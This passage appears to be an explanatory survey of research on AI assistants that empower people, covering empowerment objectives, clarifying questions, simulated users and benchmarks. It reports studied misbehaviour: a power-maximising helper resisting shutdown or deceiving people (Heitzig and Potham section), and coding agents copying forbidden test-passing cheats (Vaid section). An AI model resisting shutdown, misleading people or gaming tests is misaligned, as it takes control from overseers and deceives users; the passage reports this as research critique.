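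### Learning how much a move matters

Random simulations become less useful as the environment grows, because most of them never reach anything interesting. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead estimate effective empowerment from recorded play. Their objective is

Emp(π₁, π₂) = E[ I(b₀; s⁺ | s₀) + γ I(b₁; s⁺ | s₁) + γ² I(b₂; s⁺ | s₂) + … ]

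Here bₜ is the partner's action at step t, and s⁺ is a state a random number of steps later, about ten on average if γ is 0.9. Adding up the later terms gives the helper a reason to fetch a key now so that the partner has more control afterwards. A version that used only the present step's term did far worse.

The method trains neural networks to produce three *representations*, which are lists of numbers:

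- φ(s, a, b) represents the present state, the helper's action and the partner's action.
- φ′(s, a) leaves out the partner's action.
- ψ(s⁺) represents a later state.

The training is *contrastive*. It takes a batch of recorded moments, each with a state that came later in the same game. It then adjusts the networks so that the product φ · ψ is large for moments and later states that belong together and small for mismatched ones. If the partner pushed east in one game and reached the east room, that push should match the east room better than the north room, which came from another game. The same procedure trains φ′. Once training has converged, subtracting one product from the other gives, apart from a constant,

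φ(s, a, b) · ψ(s⁺) − φ′(s, a) · ψ(s⁺) = log [ P(s⁺ | s, a, b) / P(s⁺ | s, a) ]

This log-ratio measures how much better an observer can predict the later state after seeing the partner's move. With two of the four doors locked, a push through an open door raises the probability of the resulting room from 1/4 to 1, so the log-ratio is 2 bits. A push against a locked door raises the probability of staying put from 1/2 to 1, giving 1 bit. The average is the 1.5 bits calculated earlier.

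The helper uses the log-ratio as its reward, and training repeats three steps:

1. Play with the partner and store the states and both agents' actions.
2. Update the three representations using the stored games.
3. Update the helper's policy by reinforcement learning, with the log-ratio as the reward.

The helper has to see the partner's actions, but it never needs a list of goals or a model of how the partner chooses.

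### When does more control mean more reward?

A helper could increase its partner's influence without helping it get what it wants. Myers and colleagues address this with a theorem. Let J be the partner's average total reward over many possible goals, on a scale from 0 to 1. If γ is close enough to 1, then

√Emp ≤ (β/e) × J

where β is the partner's inverse temperature and e is about 2.72. Rearranged, the partner's average reward is at least (e/β) × √Emp, so higher effective empowerment raises the minimum.

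The proof argues that, because the horizon is long, the partner's present move has no direct effect on where it will be in the distant future. The move still helps predict that future, but only because it is evidence of the partner's goal. A Boltzmann partner's moves reveal its goal only if some moves are worth more to it than others, in which case it can gain reward by choosing well.

The theorem assumes that the partner's reward function is drawn from a uniform distribution, so no state is more likely to matter than any other. A real kitchen, however, has many states that nobody cares about, such as the exact position of every crumb. Myers and colleagues note that other distributions would need a correction to favour the states people are more likely to want.

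They also assume that every state is reachable from the start, and the proof treats the distant future as independent of the present state. This second assumption excludes permanent damage. If the helper breaks a vase that nobody can mend, the vase will still be broken in the distant future.

The partner is Boltzmann-rational and knows how the helper behaves, so it makes random slips but has no false beliefs. The long horizon makes this assumption more awkward. If γ is 0.99 and staying at the best place forever earns 1 in total, arriving one step sooner gains at most 0.01. A partner with β = 5 would then choose the faster of two moves only 51 per cent of the time. With β = 500 it would do so 99 per cent of the time, but dividing by such a large β makes the theorem's guarantee very weak. With four moves, effective empowerment can't exceed ln 4/(1 − 0.99), or about 139 in the theorem's units,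 and even at that limit the guaranteed reward is only 0.06. The theorem links empowerment to reward, but it guarantees little to a competent partner.

### The experiments of 2024

Myers and colleagues first tested the method on grids with 2, 5, 7 or 10 movable blocks. With two blocks, their helper learned more slowly than the *AvE* helper but ended up about as good. With more blocks, it did significantly better than the *AvE* helper, which did worse than one that moved at random.

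They then used three Overcooked kitchens, with a simulated partner that imitated people.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | *AvE* | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method had the highest score in every kitchen. But in Cramped Room, a random helper easily beat reward inference, which suggests that the comparison used a poor version of it. AssistanceZero later showed in Minecraft that goal inference can work well in a much larger task. The new method also had a drawback in Coordination Ring, where the helper followed its partner's lead and added onions to the pot the partner was filling, although another pot was nearly full. No people took part in these experiments.

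### A coding assistant that stops early

The first test with people came a year later, on a different task. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models to suggest code while a programmer types. A programmer writing routine code has little effective empowerment, because the next line is easy to predict. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

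The method, called Empower, takes existing programs and cuts each one at a random point. A language model then estimates the probability of the text that follows. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation for which

−log₂ P(continuation | text so far) < η

If η is 1, the continuation must have a probability above one half. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The first three together have a probability of 0.68 and all four have 0.34, so the assistant learns to stop after the third.

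The connection with empowerment is loose. A choice can't carry more information about the future than its own entropy, so predictable text gives the programmer little influence. But unpredictable text may have little influence too. For example, a variable's name can be hard to guess but make no difference to what the program does.

Ellis and colleagues first used another language model as the programmer. With an assistant based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, Empower more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the strongest alternative. They then ran a double-blind study in which 18 people worked on a programming problem with two assistants, one trained with Empower and the other using the same model without that training and limited to short suggestions.

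| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

All the problems came from programming competitions. The main measures were what people preferred, accepted and deleted, rather than whether they solved the problems. Empower's suggestions were also about half as long, so people may simply like an assistant that interrupts less.

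Users' preference for an assistant is also weak evidence that it empowers them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. Severe cases made up a small percentage of conversations, but an assistant that learns from short-term approval could still become less empowering as its ratings improve.

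### Control over the wrong things

Many goals reduce a person's options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. A helper that maximised their empowerment might discourage them from having the child. The hovering copilot had the same fault, because a craft can reach more places from the air than from the ground. One answer is to give empowerment a small weight beside other aims, as Du and colleagues did, but someone has to choose that weight.

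Influence can also be worthless. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that can connect a person's controls either to seven switches that nobody cares about or to the four outcomes they might want. In three steps, the switches allow 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. The useful controls allow only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits, because the person can reach one of four outcomes at one of three times, or none. A robot that maximises empowerment chooses the switches, so the person can't reach any goal.

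Effective empowerment avoids this mistake, because someone with one of the four goals wouldn't touch the switches, but it can miss another. Suppose a person has two buttons and two possible goals, and each button produces the intended outcome 90 per cent of the time and otherwise does nothing. If the robot swaps the wires and the person doesn't notice, the person never gets what they want. The mutual information stays at 0.9 bits, because whenever a button works, an observer can still tell from the outcome which one the person pressed. A partner who knew about the swap would switch buttons, but this method can't detect the harm to one who keeps pressing the wrong button.

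Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a chain of inequalities that explains both failures. How reliably a person can attain their possible goals sets a minimum on how much the outcome reveals about which goal they were pursuing. That information can't exceed the influence of the person's actual actions, which can't exceed their empowerment. The inequalities hold in only one direction, so high empowerment doesn't imply that a person can attain anything they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of these quantities is a safe objective by itself.

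### Other people in the room

A helper that gives one person more control may take it from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and a helper on 5×5 grids with movable boxes. The helper learned to assist only the user. The researchers counted a bystander as disempowered if its effective empowerment was lower than with a helper that acted at random.

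| What the helper could do | Bystander disempowered: helper maximised the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered: helper inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the helper stayed on the bystander's goal. In another, the bystander started behind a box in a corner, and the helper never freed it because the user had no reason to go there. The large difference in the last row probably depends on an assumption in the empowerment helper's calculation that the bystander would move at random. Because of this assumption, the helper planned around the bystander instead of stopping it.

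The results show that maximising one person's empowerment can harm others, but they don't favour goal inference. Yang and colleagues also tested adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's. In 106 layouts where helping the user had disempowered the bystander, the combined objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. A simple sum also lets a large gain for one person offset another's loss of all control.

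### Sharing power fairly

Heitzig and Potham propose an objective that limits such trades and measures power by the goals people can attain. They published a first version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and derived a revised one from axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). The revised version defines the measure in four steps.

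A goal g is a set of states that a person might want to bring about. The person's *capability* C(s, g) is 1 if the present state already satisfies the goal. Otherwise, it is the discounted probability that they would reach the goal if they pursued it. *Individual power* combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

When ζ is above 1, reliable options count for more than options that depend on chance. If ζ is 2, two certain options give 1 bit, while four options that each work half the time give 0. In the room with four doors, ignoring discounting, three open doors and the option of staying put give log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Opening the last door raises this to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, so this helper does have a reason to open it.

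The third step combines the power of all the people present:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I(s))

The sum runs over people, and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each, so P is 0. If one of them loses that bit, P becomes negative however much the other gains. The protection isn't absolute, though. With three people at 1 bit each, taking one person's only bit raises P if the other two each rise above 2 bits.

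Long-term power L then combines P over time:

L(s) = −log₂ E[ (Σ γᵗ 2^(−η P(sₜ)))^ρ ]

A larger η favours keeping power steady over time, and a larger ρ favours avoiding uncertainty. The helper is more likely to choose actions with higher long-term power, but it doesn't always choose the one with the highest, because the formula may leave out something important.

### Power for people who make mistakes

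Maximising a partner's empowerment gives a partner with poor judgement more ways to go wrong. In the earlier example, a short-sighted partner took a long route past a fountain and did better when the helper closed that route, but a helper that maximises empowerment would leave the route open.

Heitzig and Potham respond by counting only what people can attain given the mistakes they actually make. The 2025 version models a person as acting partly from habit and partly as a Boltzmann-rational planner. The 2026 version allows any model of how people act for each possible goal. In both, offering more options eventually reduces a person's power, because they choose the wrong one more often. For a Boltzmann-rational person, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is about 19 when β = 3 and ζ = 2. With 19 options, the person would choose the one they wanted only 53 per cent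 of the time, so this objective still puts a high value on variety.

It also predicts that a helper will sometimes ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and γ is 0.99, the helper does best to ask once before acting. This raises the person's discounted chance of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. The delay from a second confirmation would outweigh its benefit.

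This reply doesn't deal with the fountain, which is a possible goal just as the prize is. Shutting the long route would put the fountain out of reach. The helper also needs to know how a person would act for each goal, which it might learn from recordings of people pursuing assigned goals, as in the Minecraft study. Heitzig and Potham also suggest weighting the possible goals by what the helper has learned about the person, which would bring their objective closer to an assistance game.

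### Why the helper would make promises

Kleine Büning and colleagues assume that the helper commits to a policy. Heitzig and Potham's proposals give the helper a reason to commit. The 2025 version models people as cautious planners who expect the helper to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out, so ruling out bad actions makes it easier for them to plan.

Suppose a person wants either the east or the west door open and can press a red or a blue button. If the helper has promised nothing, either button might open the wrong door, so the person presses at random and gets the right door half the time. With ζ = 2, their power is −1 bit. If the helper promises that red means east and blue means west, a person with β = 3 presses the right button 95 per cent of the time, and their power rises to 0.86 bits. The helper can make this promise without knowing which door the person wants. The 2026 version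 proves a related result for a perfectly rational person and a helper that fully maximises long-term power. If the person thinks the helper might do anything it hasn't ruled out, the helper never does worse by committing to the policy it would have found best anyway.

Other predictions are less welcome. Under most settings, the helper would disable a button that would destroy it, since people would permanently lose its help. It would usually leave a pause button working, unless it expected people to press the button too often or considered its own help too valuable. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would lead them to coordinate badly. Heitzig and Potham point out that the helper would do these things only when doing so increased people's power as measured by the formula. This offers little reassurance, because people would most need to switch the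 helper off if the formula were wrong.

The experimental evidence is still limited. In the 2025 paper, a simulated person stood behind a locked door on a small grid, and the robot treated every open cell as a possible goal for the person. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The experiment included only one person, so it couldn't test whether the robot would share power fairly among several people.

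## Language-model assistants and underspecified requests

The helpers in the mazes and kitchens had to learn mostly from what their partner did, but an assistant built on a language model can also ask questions. It often needs to, because a typed request usually leaves out much of what the person wants, and some of what it includes may be wrong.

Suppose a customer tells her phone company's assistant that her phone has no internet. She doesn't mention that she is abroad or that she wants to keep the bill low. The assistant can see and change her account, but only she can touch the phone.

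| What has happened | Ask, act or check? | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| She reports that she has no internet | Act | Looks up her account, which costs her nothing |
| The account is in order, but roaming is off | Ask | Finds out whether she is abroad |
| She is in Spain, where roaming costs 5 euros a day | Ask | Gives the price before turning it on |
| She agrees to pay for one day | Act | Turns on roaming for a day and explains which switch to press on the phone |
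| She says she has pressed it, but still has no internet | Check | Asks which symbols she can see at the top of the screen |
| She sees an aeroplane, so she pressed the wrong switch | Act | Tells her how to undo it and find the right one |
| With the internet working, she decides to pay for the whole week | Act | Extends the roaming |

If the assistant had treated her report about the switch as true, it would have looked for a network fault. In the last row, her goal has changed, and an assistant that still followed her first answer would cut her off the next day.

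### When a question is worth asking

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) define a *conversational assistance game*. The state includes everything both sides have written, and the hidden parameter θ is the user's intent, expressed in ordinary language. The reward is how well the result fits that intent, minus the cost to the user of reading questions, answering them and dealing with wrong actions. The assistant should ask if

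expected value of acting after the answer − cost of the question and answer > value of acting now

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the fault is in the account and a 40 per cent chance that it is in the phone. The right repair earns 10 points and the wrong one earns nothing, so acting now earns 6 points on average. A question that identifies the fault raises this to 10, so it is worth asking if asking reduces the reward by less than 4 points. If the assistant is already 95 per cent sure where the fault is, the question is worth asking only if it reduces the reward by less than 0.5 points.

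Asking the question is less valuable if the customer may misdescribe the problem. If her answer is wrong one time in five, acting on it is worth 8 points, so asking gains 2 points instead of 4. If the assistant was already 95 per cent sure of its first guess, asking gains nothing, because the guess is still 83 per cent likely to be right even when she contradicts it. The assistant would therefore act on that guess whatever she answered.

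Whether the assistant should ask first also depends on whether she can correct a wrong action afterwards. Suppose getting a reliable answer reduces the reward by 1 point, and recovering from a wrong repair reduces it by 2. Asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9 points. Acting first is worth 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 9.2, because she has to correct the assistant only 40 per cent of the time. But if the wrong repair would wipe her phone, a loss of 20 points, acting first is worth only 10 − 0.4 × 20 = 2.

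Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR, an assistant that requires no training and makes this comparison before each step. A language model lists a few possible intents and weighs them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer under each intent and estimates how much better the assistant could act after hearing it.

In one test, assistants planned meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the hidden preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an assistant that asked a question at every opportunity.

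In another test, on ambiguous factual questions, assistants that asked clarifying questions to reduce their uncertainty gave answers nearly as good as REVOIR's but asked more questions. When the simulated users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections fell, while it rose with every other method. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did not test REVOIR with real users. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only together with the next one.

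Language models don't seem to weigh questions in this way unless something makes them. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was above the lowest levels. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to decide whether it has understood the question. Programming assistants may behave similarly. In *The Silent Guessing Problem*, a blog post about a Carnegie Mellon study called AMBIG-SWE, Vaughan (2026) reports that coding agents almost never ask when their instructions are ambiguous. The coding assistant trained by Ellis and colleagues avoids some guesses by stopping where the programmer has a real choice, but the programmer then has to write the rest.

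### Training a language model in an assistance game

Developers usually train chat assistants with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which rewards replies of the kind people rate highly. It normally scores one reply at a time, so a confident guess can score higher than a clarifying question, which hasn't yet produced anything useful.

Laidlaw and colleagues, who developed AssistanceZero, end their paper by proposing a different way to train language models. The assistant and the user take turns, and each message is an action. The hidden parameter is a written task description drawn from a large collection. A second language model plays the user and sees the description, while the assistant sees only the conversation. When the conversation ends, a third model, which also sees the description, judges whether the pair completed the task.

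If a judge checked the final work against the real task, the assistant would have a reason to ask questions, since a good question improves the result. It would also gain less by fooling the user, because the judge would still check the work. In a programming version, the hidden goal would be a set of tests that the finished code must pass. If the user couldn't see some of the tests, the assistant would have a reason to look for bugs the user hadn't noticed.

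This helps only as far as the description is complete. If it doesn't mention that the customer wants a low bill, an assistant that runs up charges still gets a full score. The judge is also a language model, so the assistant might learn to fool it instead of the user.

By late 2026, nobody appears to have published a language model trained under the name of an assistance game, but two projects come close. The earlier one was under way before the proposal. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with simulated users who had a goal that the assistant couldn't see. The reward for a reply is the expected score of the whole conversation:

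reward(reply) = E[ task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity ]

The training procedure estimates it by continuing the conversation for a few turns with the simulated user and scoring the result. The length is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the conversation, and λ sets how heavily it counts. A language model judges the interactivity.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately writes code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user never asked for. CollabLLM asks which splitting method the user wants and how to handle errors. A judge rating only how helpful each reply seemed preferred the code, but the whole-conversation reward was higher for CollabLLM's reply because the finished program was then correct.

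The gains in simulation were small. The best version's code passed its tests 13.0 per cent of the time, compared with 11.0 per cent for the same base model when the researchers only told it to ask questions. On maths problems, the figures were 16.5 and 12.5 per cent.

In a study of 201 people writing documents, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 per cent compared with the untrained model. People took the longest with the model told to ask questions, because it often asked unnecessary ones.

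CollabLLM also asks unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on about 53 per cent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent before training, but also on about 28 per cent of clear ones, up from 10. Suppose a needed clarifying question gains 4 points and every clarifying question loses 1. Training then raises the average score if more than about one request in seven is ambiguous. An assistant could adjust to the size of the penalty if given it, and *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains one to do this. Given the penalties for extra turns and longer answers, the assistant chooses whether to ask, guess or list several answers.

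The study by Suh and colleagues comes closest to the full proposal. In it, the simulated user and the judges knew the goal but the assistant didn't. Real people preferred the trained assistant only when its simulated user had learned from real conversations, but making the role-playing user more realistic also helped somewhat on a benchmark of real requests. The assistant trained with the plain role-player beat the untrained one 55 per cent of the time. This rose to 60 per cent when the role-player's conversations opened with real people's messages, and to 61 per cent when the role-player also had a personality trait, such as impatience. The assistant trained with the simulated user that had learned from real conversations won 68 per cent of the time.

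The advantage over the plain role-player was largest in creative writing and editing. In maths and programming it wasn't statistically significant, perhaps because success there depends more on solving the problem than on finding out what the user wants.

CollabLLM's simulated user was also a role-player, and people still preferred the resulting assistant. Suh and colleagues copied the design of its user study, including the three kinds of document. But the two projects used different models, rewards and instructions for the role-player, so comparing them doesn't show why only CollabLLM succeeded. It may have succeeded because its reward for interactivity made the assistant more engaging, whether or not the simulated user was realistic.

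Suh and colleagues had a language model summarise what each person was trying to do in a real conversation, and used these summaries as the hidden goals. Anything the person wanted but never revealed to the chatbot is therefore missing from the goal, so the assistant gets no reward for discovering it.

### When the user has to act

Writing assistants do most of the work themselves, but in the phone example the customer has to carry out some steps and may get them wrong. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests this situation. An assistant has 13 tools for a phone company's records, and a simulated customer has 30 tools for a simulated phone. Each of the 114 tasks combines between two and nine faults, and the assistant succeeds if the phone works at the end.

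Barres and colleagues also let the assistant control the phone directly, to measure how much harder the customer made the task. The two OpenAI models they compared did 18 and 25 percentage points worse when they had to guide the customer instead. The models in the study also tended to do worse with customers who knew little about technology, such as a retired librarian who finds step-by-step instructions confusing.

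The best current models solve almost all of these tasks, which involve guiding a simulated customer through a known procedure. *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a results page from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 at 99.1 per cent and GLM-4.7-Flash at 98.8 per cent. These scores are little evidence of how well the models handle an unknown reward, because the assistant has a repair manual and knows that the customer wants a working phone. It only has to find out which settings are wrong.

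Newer tests are harder, though not always because of the user. Sierra, which also made the earlier test, included banking tasks in *τ³-Bench* that require an assistant to find the right rules among 698 documents and carry them out in the right order. At launch, the best model solved about 25 per cent of the tasks, and only 40 per cent when given exactly the documents it needed, so much of the difficulty lies in applying the rules. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now lists Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3 per cent, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5. These scores are weak evidence of how well an assistant works with a customer.

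Sierra also introduced telephone versions of its tasks, with background noise and callers who interrupt. When an assistant misheard one letter of a name or code, it often couldn't confirm who the caller was, and everything after that failed. *MM-tau-p²* (2026) is closer to the phone example. Its users vary in expertise, leave out information, correct the assistant and add requirements partway through.

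### How closely do simulated users resemble people?

All of these tests depend on simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks, with the same assistant. The simulated users behaved more alike than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong, and these differences could change how often the assistant succeeded. They also often rated the assistant more generously than people did. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people in such tests. A score of 99 per cent with simulated customers may therefore overstate an assistant's performance with real ones.

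Making a simulated user more reliable can make it less realistic. Barres and colleagues had people read conversations and mark the simulated customer's errors. In the airline tasks, where the customer could only talk, 47 per cent of conversations contained an error. In the phone tasks, where the customer had tools and mostly did as the assistant asked, 16 per cent contained an error, and 6 per cent contained one that made the task impossible. Fewer errors make the test fairer, because the assistant shouldn't lose points for the simulated customer's mistakes. But real customers forget things and press the wrong switch, and an assistant can't learn to handle such mistakes from a simulated customer that seldom makes them.

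A more capable language model isn't necessarily better at imitating a person. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), GPT-5 and the large model Qwen3.5-397B imitated particular users only slightly better than a much smaller model did. The paper instead rewards a simulated user when a judge can't tell its messages from the real person's. It also had 360 people compare the simulated and real messages.

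Other work tries to give simulated users better reasons for what they write. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulated user first decides privately whether the assistant followed its instructions fully, partly or not at all, so that its next message can complain or correct the assistant if warranted. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) rewards a simulated user both for covering every part of its task and for conversing naturally. Neither goal is enough alone, because a natural conversation that strays from the task is a poor test of whether the assistant can complete it.

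### When the partner is another AI agent

An assistant may also work alongside other AI agents and see what they have done. If it learns what people want by watching its partners, should it learn from these agents too?

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which about 20,000 agents were given programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated by writing the forbidden code. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

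Unlike the phone customer, the person here had stated the rule plainly. Suppose an agent still thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the person only wants the tests to pass. It assumes that its teammates know what the person wants, and that they would cheat 90 per cent of the time if cheating is welcome and 7 per cent of the time if it isn't. If it sees a teammate cheat, it raises its probability that cheating is welcome to 59 per cent. But the teammates had the same instructions and knew no more than the agent did, so they were equally likely to cheat whether or not it was welcome. The agent should have kept its probability at 10 per cent.

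Methods for learning a reward from a partner's behaviour assume that the partner knows something about the reward that the helper doesn't. A teammate that is also guessing doesn't meet this condition. The label added little information about what the person wanted, because it came from an automatic check that accepted any code that passed the visible tests, including the faulty code.

It is less clear why the agents cheated. According to Vaid, they may have taken the accepted cheat as permission, or it may have shown them a method they wouldn't otherwise have found or tried.

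There is good evidence that apparent permission makes agents more likely to cheat. When Vaid showed agents the same cheat but added that an audit had later reversed its acceptance, the share who copied it fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Permission also had an effect when there was no cheat to copy. Of 68 agents working alone who were told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team record and were not told this.

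Permission can't be the whole explanation, though, because 68 per cent still copied the cheat after the reversal. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them cheated. Showing lone agents working code, without attributing it to anyone, raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

When the cheat had no label, most agents that knew the method did not use it if an honest teammate had posted a warning about the faulty test and the rule. Only 18 of 84 agents copied the cheat after the warning, compared with 54 of 84 without one. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. In a separate experiment, 82 per cent of warned agents cheated when the cheat was labelled "accepted", compared with 20 per cent when it had no label.

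The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the results don't show how often such a chain would start in ordinary use.

The experiments also didn't measure what the agents believed the person wanted. Some may have concluded that the rule no longer applied, while others may have known that it did and ignored it. Agents often wrote that they copied because of the acceptance, but Vaid warns that written reasoning can leave out the real cause. The remedy depends on the cause, because an agent that has misread the goal needs a better model of which teammates know it, but such a model wouldn't stop an agent that already understands the goal from cheating.
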